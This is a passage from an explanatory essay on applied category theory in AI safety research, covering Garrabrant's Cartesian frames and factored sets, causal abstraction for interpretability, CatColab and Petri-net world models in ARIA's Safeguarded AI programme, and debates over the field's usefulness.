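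Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, after Po-Hsiang Chu, who studied them in the 1970s. Garrabrant renamed them because reading them as agents raises different questions.

### The umbrella example

An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment decides whether it rains. An agent that cannot take the weather into account has only the first two rows of this table.

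| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | none, rain | none, sun |
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella, rain | none, sun |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | none, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent can ensure a property of the world if some row contains only worlds with that property, and it can prevent the property if some row contains no such world. It controls the property if it can do both. The two-row agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It doesn't control the weather, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

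An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first in worlds with the property and the second in all others. To observe rain, the two-row agent would need a row for taking an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun, which it lacks. The four-row agent has a row for every combination, so it observes rain. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, which the two-row agent does not.

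Observing something therefore means being able to make one's choice depend on it. An agent that sees the rain but must either carry an umbrella every day or never carry one doesn't observe the rain in this sense.

Garrabrant proves that an agent cannot both control and observe the same property if the environment has at least one option. For example, an agent that controls whether it carries an umbrella cannot also observe this, because it would need the option "carry an umbrella if and only if I don't carry one", which contradicts itself.

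The definitions have odd results in extreme cases. An agent with only one option observes everything, because there is nothing to combine, while an agent that chooses the whole world observes nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this may be counter-intuitive. Adding a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born puts the meteor world in every row, so the agent no longer controls whether it has an umbrella. Garrabrant recovers the ordinary answer with an operation called assuming, which deletes the column.

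### What the categorical operations add

An arrow from a frame (A, E) to a frame (B, F) is a pair of maps, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F, where · and ⋆ are the two tables. As in a lens, one map goes forward and the other back. An arrow lets the first agent deal with the second agent's environment, so the second agent is at least as strong as the first. There is an arrow from the two-row frame to the four-row frame, which leaves every option and the weather unchanged. There is none in the other direction, because the two-row agent has nothing to match "umbrella only if it rains".

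Once frames form a category, general constructions such as the product can be applied to them. For example, suppose one agent lives only in the rain and another only in the sun, each with the options "umbrella" and "no umbrella". In their product, the agent chooses one option for each kind of weather, and the environment chooses which kind occurs. The product has 2 × 2 = 4 rows, the same as in the table. The agent that sees the weather is therefore the product of an agent for rain and an agent for sun.

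Another operation changes the level of description. If we care only about whether the agent gets wet, we can replace each of the four worlds with "wet" or "dry". The rows "umbrella" and "umbrella only if it rains" both become dry–dry, and the other two both become wet–dry. After we delete the duplicate rows, the informed agent's table is the same as the uninformed agent's. Seeing the weather doesn't help at this level of description, because an agent can stay dry by always carrying the umbrella. This change of description is a functor, so a comparison that holds between two detailed frames also holds between their coarser versions.

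Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a later paper for philosophers, concentrate on subagents. Suppose a valve opens only if two officials both turn their keys. As a team, they control whether it opens. From one official's point of view, the other is part of the environment:

| Option | The other turns the key | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the key | open | closed |
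| Don't turn it | closed | closed |

Each official can prevent the valve from opening but cannot ensure that it opens. A subagent can also be the larger agent after it has made a commitment. For example, the two-row umbrella carrier is the four-row one after it commits to ignoring the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any subagent can be obtained from the larger agent by having it make a commitment and then dividing it into team members.

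The officials' separate tables do not determine the team's table. If the valve also needs a third key, held by an outsider, each official's table is the same as before once duplicate columns are removed, but the two officials together can no longer open the valve without the outsider. As with Alice's question about the linked points, the record is too coarse. Recording which keys were turned, instead of only whether the valve opened, fixes this.

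Category theory gives a one-line definition of a subagent. Let ⊥ be the frame in which the agent simply picks the world. Then a frame C is a subagent of a frame D if every arrow from C to ⊥ splits into an arrow from C to D and an arrow from D to ⊥. Garrabrant calls this definition opaque but short in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021). It agrees with a more intuitive definition, which is part of the case for both. Category theory helped check whether the concept was natural, though a simple definition may still be the wrong one for a given purpose.

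Cartesian frames clarify what an agent can do at different levels of description. They do not identify agents, because any table counts as a frame, including one whose rows list what the weather could do. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the theory still lacks probabilities, so it cannot yet express that an agent maximises its expected payoff. Researchers in related areas have taken up the idea, though not yet for practical use. One set out to formalise the results in higher-order logic, and another related frames to his own theory of models.

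### Why Garrabrant moved to factored sets

A frame's table assumes that the agent's choice and the environment's choice can vary independently. By the end of the work on frames, Garrabrant wanted to derive this independence from something more basic. Frames also have no built-in notion of time, whereas a finite factored set provides both a notion of time and a more basic structure from which to derive independence.

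A variable on a set of worlds is a question that sorts them into groups. A factorization is a set of such questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. The four umbrella worlds can be factorized by "Is it raining?" and "Is there an umbrella?", or by "Is it raining?" and "Does the umbrella match the weather?" We can't tell from the four worlds alone which questions are basic.

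Data can help. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and someone makes the right choice about carrying an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 90% of sunny days. They carry it on 27 rainy days and 7 sunny ones, and leave it at home on 3 rainy days and 63 sunny ones. Whether the choice is right is independent of the weather. It is not independent of whether they carry the umbrella, because the choice is right on 79% of the days with an umbrella and 95% of the days without one.

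This is enough to infer that the weather comes before the umbrella. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that settles its value, and one variable is before another if its history is a strictly smaller part of the other's. Write H_R, H_U and H_M for the histories of rain, umbrella and match in any factored set that fits the data. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The umbrella and the match together tell us whether it rained, so every factor in H_R is in H_U or H_M.
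2. Rain and the match are independent, so H_R and H_M have no factor in common. Everything in H_R is therefore in H_U.
3. By the same reasoning, everything in H_M is in H_U.
4. The match varies, so H_M is not empty. H_U therefore contains something that H_R lacks, and rain is before the umbrella.

The step from independence to separate histories relies on the main theorem of *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021). In the theorem's simplest form, two variables have no common factor exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Garrabrant also proves a version for variables that are independent given a third, and uses it to infer the order of a chain of three variables.

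The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already shown how to use graphs to infer causal order from statistics. With only the variables "rain" and "umbrella", Pearl's basic method cannot find a direction, since either might cause the other, or something else might cause both. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, explains that factored sets can infer more because they also treat whether the two match as a variable. Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order where factored sets cannot, because it assumes more about which variables are basic.

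### Objections to factored sets

The main objections are in the comments on the AI Alignment Forum post of the same talk, Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021). One of them concerns coincidences. If it rains on exactly half the days and the person is still right 90% of the time, then whether the umbrella matches the weather is independent of both the weather and the umbrella. The argument above then proves that the weather and the umbrella each come before the other. Garrabrant replied that the method, like Pearl's, assumes that the probabilities contain no such coincidences, and suggested adding symmetries to the theory to handle these cases.

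The useful case also requires the person to be equally accurate in all weather. If they are right on 80% of rainy days but 95% of sunny ones, the match depends on the weather and the argument does not apply. Garrabrant never claimed that it always would, but a method that rarely applies to real data has limited use.

Another objection is about the meaning of "before". Suppose Bob looks inside ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on fewer envelopes, so its history is smaller and it comes "before" Bob's, although she learned everything from him. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that calling this relation causal was not quite right. Garrabrant answered that this was partly why the talk spoke of time instead, and that a variable is just the information it contains. Asked what a scientist could conclude from such an order, Garrabrant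 admitted having no great answer, "which isn't a great sign". One suggestion was that anything useless for learning about the later variable is also useless for learning about the earlier one.

The computation is also hard. Three yes-or-no variables give eight worlds, which have 1,681 factorizations, and twelve worlds have more than 13 million. The factored set that explains the data may contain more worlds than the data can distinguish, so a program cannot check every candidate. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if one variable must come before another.

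The theory uses almost no category theory. Garrabrant told AXRP that it "could be category theory" and that most of the categorical version was already worked out. But Garrabrant kept changing things while working in that language and did not finish. Sets also require less background from readers. The proof of the main theorem did not need category theory, and Garrabrant left the translation for somebody else.

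Some ideas from Cartesian frames carry over to factored sets. There, a choice observes an event if the choice doesn't affect whether the event happens and makes no difference when the event doesn't happen. For example, "what I do if it rains" observes rain. An agent observes the weather if its choice splits into one such part for rain and another for sun. The categorical product gave the same division in Cartesian frames.

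Factored sets did not settle what an agent is, however. Garrabrant had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which a future meal causes a trip to the shop because the agent plans for it. Factored sets gave a stricter account of time, which made this harder to say, and Garrabrant told AXRP that the result was feeling "a little more confused" about how to define agents than before. People outside the group discussed the idea more readily than they used it. One reviewer who had thought a good deal about factored sets still went back to Pearl's diagrams without quite knowing why. In 2024, Garrabrant and several co-authors extended the theory under the name factored space models.

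### Structured active inference

St Clere Smithe took a different approach to agency, starting from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent has a model of how its observations arise and acts to bring them into line with that model. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) generalises the theory using categorical systems theory, the field to which Libkind and Myers's work belongs. An agent's model becomes a system with an interface, and the agent is a controller for that system, so the model's outputs are the agent's inputs and vice versa.

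An agent's interface may change with the situation. For example, a software agent might be able to open a file only when the file is closed, and to read or close it only when it is open. A policy for such an agent has a type that records the actions available in each situation. A type checker could then reject a policy that tries to read a closed file. Smithe calls the use of typed policies "an important step towards safe artificial agents", because they can be formally verified.

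The type only limits the form of a policy, so a correctly typed agent may still read a file it should leave alone unless the specification also lists such files. Smithe's extended abstract offers a framework, not a verified agent, so its value for safety depends on somebody using it to verify one. Its definition of an agent also starts from an interface the modeller has chosen, whereas Garrabrant's frames were meant for comparing different boundaries. Smithe wrote it at the research lab of Verses, a company that develops active inference, so the idea at least has a route into software.

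### When is a simple causal model faithful to a complex one?

Category theorists have made more definite progress on abstraction. Suppose two heaters warm a room to 15 + 2a + 2b degrees, where a and b are their settings. A simpler model uses only the total setting, t = a + b, and gives a temperature of 15 + 2t. Settings of 1 and 3 give 23 degrees, as do settings of 4 and 0, because only the total matters. If the second heater is moved beside an open window, so that the temperature is 15 + 2a + b, the same two pairs of settings give 20 and 23 degrees. "Set the total to 4" no longer has a single effect, so the simple model is not faithful.

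In general, write L(i) for the outcome of an intervention i in the detailed model, H for the simple model, and τ for the translation from detailed to simple. The simple model is faithful if

τ(L(i)) = H(τ(i))

for every intervention that matters. Intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Maps between Moore machines satisfy the same kind of condition.

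Causality researchers had defined several versions of this condition without category theory. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), an early categorical treatment, defines a category of finite causal models and shows that when abstractions are applied in sequence, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. For example, if simplifying a model introduces an error of at most 0.02, and simplifying the result adds at most 0.03, the total error is at most 0.05.

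*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a causal model as a functor from a graph of which variables affect which into a Markov category. The functor sends each variable to its possible values and each mechanism to a table of probabilities. An abstraction is then a natural transformation, a family of translations between two functors for which applying a mechanism and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the corresponding mechanism. For the heaters, this condition is the equation above.

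*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also uses natural transformations, but makes explicit the questions people ask of a model, such as "What happens if we set the total to 4?" Each model has a functor that represents its answers. The paper recovers several earlier definitions as special cases, including exact transformations and abstractions that preserve counterfactuals. It also covers non-causal models, provided they are compositional. Here category theory has organized the many existing definitions and made them easier to compare.

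### Interpreting neural networks

Such definitions matter for compositional interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model through the meanings of its parts and how they are joined. A causal model with a few named variables suits this approach. A large neural network also has a string diagram, but the diagram explains little because its wires may carry thousands of numbers whose meaning nobody knows. Researchers therefore look for a simple causal model that the network implements, and test whether it is a faithful abstraction of the network.

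The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of its neurons stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the values of those neurons, and inserts them while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Repeating this for many pairs of inputs tests the equation above on a sample of interventions, but doesn't prove that the equation holds for all of them.

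The relevant quantity may be spread across several neurons. If one neuron holds x + y and another holds x − y, neither holds x, but half their sum equals x. Garrabrant similarly suggested on AXRP that individual neurons might be a poor choice of variables, much as a network could be using "Does the umbrella match?" where we look for "Is it raining?" Interpretability researchers handle this by searching for combinations of neurons, called distributed representations. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* gives a formal account of this practice, which earlier work had treated implicitly.

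Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions and the search for distributed variables before the categorical papers appeared, and without using functors. Other interpretability researchers have used these methods on language models. The categorical papers explain how the methods fit together, but researchers can use the methods without reading those papers.

They also leave open which translations τ to allow. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network counts as implementing any algorithm if τ may be arbitrarily complicated, because τ can then do the computation itself. The equation for a faithful abstraction still holds, so writing it as a natural transformation does not exclude these cases. Researchers usually restrict τ to simple linear maps, and whether this is the right restriction depends on how networks store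 information.

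## What software has come out of this, and who uses it?

Epidemiologists and grid engineers need software to use a theory of joining models. The Open Game Engine covers games, and the string-diagram model checkers cover tasks with stages. For models in general, the main program is CatColab, an open-source website where several people can work on a model at the same time. The Topos Institute released the first version in October 2024. Patterson (2024) announced it in *CatColab* as a way for people to build models in languages derived from category theory without training in the subject.

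### Building and joining a model in CatColab

A CatColab document mixes ordinary text with formal declarations. The modeller begins by choosing a logic, which is CatColab's name for a small language suited to one kind of model. CatColab has logics for database schemas, Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams and other kinds of model. One of the simplest is for causal loop diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another carries a plus sign if an increase in the first tends to increase the second, and a minus sign if it tends to decrease it.

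Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) demonstrates joining with predators and prey. The modeller first makes a small diagram for any predator and its prey, with two arrows:

Prey → Predator (+)

Predator → Prey (−)

More prey feed more predators, which eat more prey, so the loop counteracts any change. The modeller then opens a new document, declares the variables Grass, Rabbit and Fox, and adds an "Instantiate" cell, which brings in a copy of the predator-prey model. In this copy, Prey becomes Grass and Predator becomes Rabbit, while in a second copy, Prey becomes Rabbit and Predator becomes Fox. The copies share Rabbit, so the joined diagram has three variables.

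The joined diagram has a path from Fox to Grass that neither copy had. It goes through two minuses, which make a plus, so more foxes mean fewer rabbits and more grass. This rule of signs is part of the logic, so it applies to every causal loop diagram. Each logic comes from a double theory, a small double category that lists the kinds of thing a model may contain, the kinds of link between them, and the kind of link that results when one follows another. The double theory for causal loop diagrams has one kind of thing, two kinds of link and the rule of signs. CatColab therefore uses double categories one level higher than Libkind and Myers do, to describe the languages in which people write models rather than the systems themselves.

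The program joins models using DoubleTT, a type theory by Owen Lynch. DoubleTT treats a model much like a programming record with named fields. A larger model can contain two copies of a smaller one, with a field in the first copy required to equal a field in the second.

At first, modellers could join models by sharing variables only in the simpler logics. Since Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* came out in June 2026, they have been able to do so in every logic and see a wiring diagram of how the models are joined. They can also write their own differential equations, as long as the terms are polynomials. Each term contributes separately to a variable's rate of change, so the joined model adds up the contributions to a shared variable, as with the glued Petri nets.

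However, both models must use the same logic. Topos Institute's *CatColab* page lists combining models from different logics as a feature of future versions. Until then, someone with an epidemic model in one logic and a power grid model in another has to rewrite one of them. This matters because joining models across fields was Dalrymple's main reason for wanting category theory.

### What CatColab can check

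Most of CatColab's analyses draw a model, simulate it or search it for patterns such as feedback loops. The program also rejects a model that breaks the rules of its logic. Version 0.4 added a stronger check, which tests whether a Petri net could ever get from a given starting arrangement of tokens to certain other arrangements.

A hospital manager could use this check to find the bed shortage that arises only when the infection and hospital nets are joined. With three susceptible people, one infected person and one free bed, the joined net has 24 reachable arrangements, few enough for a program to check them all. With 100 people, one of them infected at the start, and ten beds, there are 51,270. The announced check runs on the joined net, so it needs more computation as that net grows. CatColab does not yet offer the certificate for each part and short check of the wiring that Capucci and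 Myers describe.

Its developers are also building checks for data, which they describe in Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, part of a notebook on the ARIA programme. They argue that language models have made code and spreadsheets easy to produce but the assumptions behind them harder to keep consistent. Their approach is to have the language model work inside a strict formal description, which a separate program checks.

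The developers' example is a public sample of US flight bookings in three tables. A ticket contains one or more markets, each covering one direction of travel, and a market contains one or more coupons, each covering one flight. The developers ask a language model to write a schema for the tables and import the data. They then add a rule that a coupon's direct link to a ticket must lead to the same ticket as the link through its market. If coupon 12 belongs to market 5 and market 5 belongs to ticket 2, but the row for coupon 12 lists ticket 3, the checker reports an error. Once the rule holds for all the data, the direct link is redundant and the developers can delete that column. The language model can also propose rules. Many of them held in the data and some did not, so a checker that is not a language model has to decide.

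An ordinary SQL database can reject a coupon whose market does not exist, and a programmer can add code to enforce the rule about tickets. The categorical version adds maps between schemas, which transfer the data when the schema changes. The developers consider schema changes the weak point of SQL, where they usually take a mixture of special commands and hand-written code. They concede that software for this theory has developed slowly, and that their own earlier version, written in the programming language Julia, is hard even for programmers to use.

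### From epidemiology software to CatColab's users

That earlier version belongs to AlgebraicJulia, the collection of Julia packages from which CatColab took many of its ideas. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) describes how AlgebraicJulia users were already joining Petri nets, including predator-prey nets, with wiring diagrams. Baez, the computer scientist Nathaniel Osgood and others used the same approach for stock-flow models in public health, and built a web editor called ModelCollab so that modellers could draw the diagrams without writing Julia. CatColab extends this to many kinds of diagram. It still makes little use of the older packages, since its connection to Julia in version 0.6 supports only one proof-of-concept analysis. In *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, Cuffaro (2026) presented work on connecting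 it to Decapodes, a Julia package that simulates physical systems such as fluids.

The best-documented users are in Osgood's laboratory in Saskatoon, Canada. Osgood (2025), in *Nathaniel Osgood*, describes a day when two teams of people with experience of homelessness spent up to two hours drawing causal loop diagrams of what drives it in their city. Laboratory staff helped run the discussions, but the participants chose the variables, arrows and signs. Osgood planned to use CatColab to find the feedback loops in each diagram and then in the two combined, and called it perhaps the most important tool for learning from the diagrams.

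Combining the two teams' diagrams could well matter. If one team draws an arrow from eviction to poor health and the other draws one from poor health to eviction, neither diagram contains a loop, but the joined diagram has one in which each problem makes the other worse. CatColab could not yet join causal loop diagrams when Osgood wrote, but it gained that feature six months later.

These people used the software on a real problem, but they were already familiar with the theory. Osgood has worked with Baez on categorical software for years, and three of the four students who helped that day had a strong background in applied category theory. A month earlier, students from their laboratory had also made a set of example diagrams in CatColab, which Baez (2025), in *ACT for Public Health*, recommended to other category theorists.

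In January 2026, the developers announced that the program was far enough along for them to have serious conversations with experts in other disciplines. That month Tim Hosgood, one of the developers, helped run a workshop on formal modelling in global health. In a March talk, *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) argued that building such a model is useful but complex, and that the right tools make it considerably easier. More than a year after the first release, he also asked what people mean when they say that categorical modelling makes assumptions explicit, a fair question about one of the program's main selling points.

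CatColab is still young software. The Topos Institute described it as an early alpha version in May 2025, and v0.6 was still the latest release on the institute's blog in late November 2026. The institute was hiring software engineers in Oxford at that time, but its UK branch depends largely on ARIA, whose programme ends in late 2027. Figures on how many people use CatColab, or how much time it saves them, are hard to find.

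### GLAIVE and Petri nets as world models

Most programming languages do not check a programmer's claim that a translation respects the chaining of arrows. For example, a compiler would accept a program that prices a through train journey by adding up the separate tickets, although fares do not usually add up this way. With ARIA funding, Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs and their colleagues at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) set out to design a type theory, the formal core of a programming language, that has functors and other categorical structures built in. They meant to use it to prove theorems that the programme needed.

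ARIA lists this project as closed, which means that it has ended, not that it failed. GLAIVE itself continues. According to Master's funding request on Manifund, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, GLAIVE has a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy to study machine-generated proofs. This moves it closer to the mainstream of AI-assisted mathematics.

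Master works on world models through a separate organisation, Coherence Research. ARIA gave it £279,000 and has since continued it into the programme's third phase. The work concerns stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, which add chance, continuous change and data to the plain nets described earlier. Ink & Switch's notebook explains them with a model, built up in four steps, of a company that delivers liquid gas to its customers' tanks.

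| Version | What it adds | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain net | Tokens for units of gas, orders and a tanker | Can the tank get stuck empty? |
| Random delays | A rate for each event, and a second customer | How often does a customer run out? |
| Colours | Data on each token, such as which gas a tanker carries | Would a different mix of tankers help? |
| Continuous change | Gas levels and pressures that vary smoothly | How much gas escapes if tanks are kept fuller? |

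The plain net is enough to reveal a mistake. Suppose the company sends a new load after every 8 units the customer uses, and ignores the gas that boils off. If a tank starts with 42 units and the customer uses 7 while the other 35 boil away, the tank ends up empty and no order ever goes out. The plain net doesn't represent speed, so it can't be used to work out how likely this is. In the version with random delays, the customer uses gas five times as fast as it boils off, so the mistake is extremely unlikely to cause trouble unless the customer stops work for a long time.

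With rates, the model can also account for waiting. One customer's tank loses about 0.96 units an hour, so a reserve of 16 units lasts about 17 hours. If the only tanker has just set out for the other customer, it needs about 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first customer. The total is about 19 hours, so the first customer runs out.

Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of aircraft collisions. The problem resembles Dalrymple's, since such collisions are too rare to observe in tests and depend on machines, people and physics together. So the programme's most developed format for world models came from aviation safety work that did not use category theory.

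Master's team wants to use category theory to address the main weakness of Petri nets, which is that the number of possible states explodes as a net grows. The team plans to prove compositionality theorems to keep that number under control. So far it has delivered an initial model-checking method that relies on random simulation, and Petrinaut, a web-based editor for Petri nets, now uses it. Simulation gives estimates rather than certificates. To be 95% confident that a failure has a probability below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the conclusion applies only to the model.

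HASH, the company that makes Petrinaut, leads the programme's research on how people and AI agents work together on models. It reports working with firms on chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains and is looking for partners in other industries. This gives the Petri nets a route to industrial users that CatColab lacks. Version 0.6 of CatColab can import nets from Petrinaut as an experimental feature.

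### The promised definition and the cybersecurity projects

ARIA's theory teams do not seem to have published the single definition of modelling languages they were to write, and ARIA's page still describes it as an intended output. Kammar's project on a core representation, which judging by its title was a natural starting point for the definition, has closed, but the programme has about a year left.

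Judging by the software, the teams may have been moving away from a single language anyway. CatColab offers a growing collection of logics and a common method for defining them, while Ink & Switch's notebook presents one expressive kind of Petri net as the format for systems that mix machines with software. Either could serve the programme, but an AI company that wanted to train its models on a single language would have to decide which to use.

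The cybersecurity projects need machine-checked proofs about working software, which CatColab and Petrinaut, as released, cannot produce. Engineers usually produce such proofs with a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, or with a programming language that has a built-in verifier. It is unclear whether any of the eight teams uses categorical tools for other purposes, such as describing how components connect, but the teams could meet ARIA's requirements without such tools.

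### Two cases from outside AI safety

The ZX-calculus is an example of what success looks like. Bob Coecke and Ross Duncan introduced this language of string diagrams for quantum computing in 2008. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits. In error-corrected quantum computers, a gate called the T gate usually takes far more resources than most others, so engineers want circuits with as few T gates as possible.

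A T gate is a rotation by 45 degrees, and a ZX diagram draws it as a dot labelled with that angle. Two connected dots of the same colour can merge into one, adding their angles, so two T gates in a row become a single rotation by 90 degrees, which takes fewer resources to run. This also works if the same quantum bit controls an operation on another one between the two T gates. A list of gates would show the T gates as separated, but in the diagram the control is another dot of the same colour with an angle of zero, so all three dots merge and the T gates still combine into one 90-degree rotation.

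Aleks Kissinger and John van de Wetering built such rules into a program called PyZX. In 2020 they reported that, on most of their test circuits, it matched or beat the best earlier methods that used no extra quantum bits, in some cases leaving half as many T gates. It reduced one small arithmetic circuit from 28 T gates to 8, where the best previous method left 16. The program can also check the result by joining the new circuit to the reverse of the old one. If the diagram simplifies to plain wires, the two circuits do the same thing.

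Other methods have since overtaken PyZX on some of these counts. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum found circuits with fewer T gates by searching for ways to break up a table of numbers, though it generally needs extra quantum bits. But people who design error-corrected quantum computers also use ZX diagrams to plan operations, so the calculus is now useful even where PyZX doesn't hold the record. Unlike CatColab, the calculus also had the advantage of serving one subject where everyone agrees on what to minimize, so better diagram rules immediately give a smaller number.

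The categorical query language CQL is closer to the work at Topos. It builds on David Spivak and others' treatment of databases as functors, and its main use is merging databases. Suppose one clinic has records of three patients, another has records of four, and a rule states that patients with the same health-service number are the same person. If two people appear in both, the merged database has 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 patients. The databases are glued along their shared patients, just as two Petri nets are glued along their shared places.

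CQL uses automated theorem proving to find contradictions between data and the rules the data must satisfy. If every patient must have exactly one family doctor, but the clinics list Dr Shah and Dr Patel for the same person, the rules imply that the two doctors are the same, and therefore that the names "Shah" and "Patel" are equal. A hand-written script might miss this contradiction and silently keep whichever name it read last. In 2019 Kristopher Brown, Spivak and Ryan Wisnesky used CQL to combine the Open Quantum Materials Database with other collections of data on materials.

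Wisnesky leads Conexus AI, a company that sells this approach to data integration and, as Baez notes, also applies it to checking the output of language models. The consultant John D. Cook is sceptical of most claims to have found useful applications of category theory, but in *Category theory for data science* he found CQL promising, partly because its makers described it so modestly, though he had not had time to look at it closely. CQL does something specific that ordinary tools make difficult, so it is a better candidate for a working tool than a diagram of a database would be. It has not spread as the ZX-calculus has, and most companies still merge their data with SQL and scripts.

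### Is category theory "just a language"?

Category theorists have argued about this among themselves. In *Category theory is just a language*, a November 2023 discussion on their Zulip chat server, Nicodemus (2023) asked how to answer people who dismiss the subject in those words. He thought it had mathematical content, but he had also read enthusiastic papers that restate everything in new terms and been left wondering what the point was.

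Baez objected to the word "just". He argued that two programming languages can express the same programs and still differ greatly in what people manage to write with them, and that the Channel Tunnel is useful even though people can swim the Channel. In the epidemiology software, he said, a programmer could work out how to subdivide the population in one kind of model without category theory, but AlgebraicJulia has a single operation that does this for a very wide range of models. He admitted that the team had not yet made full use of this generality.

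Capucci, playing devil's advocate, set a stricter standard, that a new language should let people state things nobody had stated before and that interest speakers of the old language. He thought little applied category theory met both conditions, and he included his own work in this judgement. More often, he wrote, researchers solve a new problem that specialists in the field do not care about. An engineer who had just finished a master's degree in medical imaging described an even simpler standard from his own field, which is that somebody builds a system with the new idea and it produces images at least as good as the existing ones.

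Others doubted that the dispute was worth having. One participant argued that calling category theory just a language is an empty accusation, because all mathematics is language in the end, and said he felt no need to convert anyone. Another thought type theory, which has faced the same accusation, had an easy answer in the verified compiler CompCert and the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, because neither was possible without such tools. He asked what the equivalent answer would be for condensed mathematics, a recent theory that lets mathematicians handle analysis more like algebra. His question is also hard to answer for the categorical work in Safeguarded AI, since the programme is trying to produce the kind of results he cited for type theory, and its cybersecurity projects will probably rely on type theory to do it.

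ARIA's programme revived the argument in August 2025, when about 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, wrote that he watched it with "fascination and profoundly mixed emotions". He had chosen not to take part, although the programme was using some of his mathematics. That mathematics had also helped inspire Libkind and Myers's theory, and his team uses it to model epidemics. His doubts were mainly about consequences. He was glad ARIA was paying category theorists to make AI safer rather than more powerful, but he did not want to leave it to history to decide what people would do with his work. He said he had no idea whether the programme would succeed.

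Capucci, who works on the programme, replied in the comments that its categorical part is a toolkit for modelling and verifying systems piece by piece. He said that much of the work combines existing methods, and that the new part "is mostly in doing all of it at once". The methods he listed include model checking with and without neural networks, Baez and Courser's way of joining systems, languages for probability, and program verification.

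He did not mean this as a criticism of the work, which he called next-generation control theory. His example was balancing electricity grids, which human experts still mostly do and which the move to clean energy makes more important. Machine learning could do it more efficiently, but only if engineers can model the grid, train a controller and verify it. The methods for these steps come from different fields, and someone has to make them fit together. Codd's algebra of tables also used sets and logic that mathematicians had known for decades, and people don't consider that a flaw.

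But Codd's pieces did fit together, and a database can run a query from start to finish without anyone translating it by hand. The ARIA tools do not yet fit together this way. A modeller can draw and simulate a net in Petrinaut and carry it into CatColab with an experimental import, but has no standard way to get from there to a trained controller and a certificate that a small program can check. Capucci's defence will be much stronger once somebody can take one model, of a gas depot or a stretch of the grid, through all of those steps without writing it out again.
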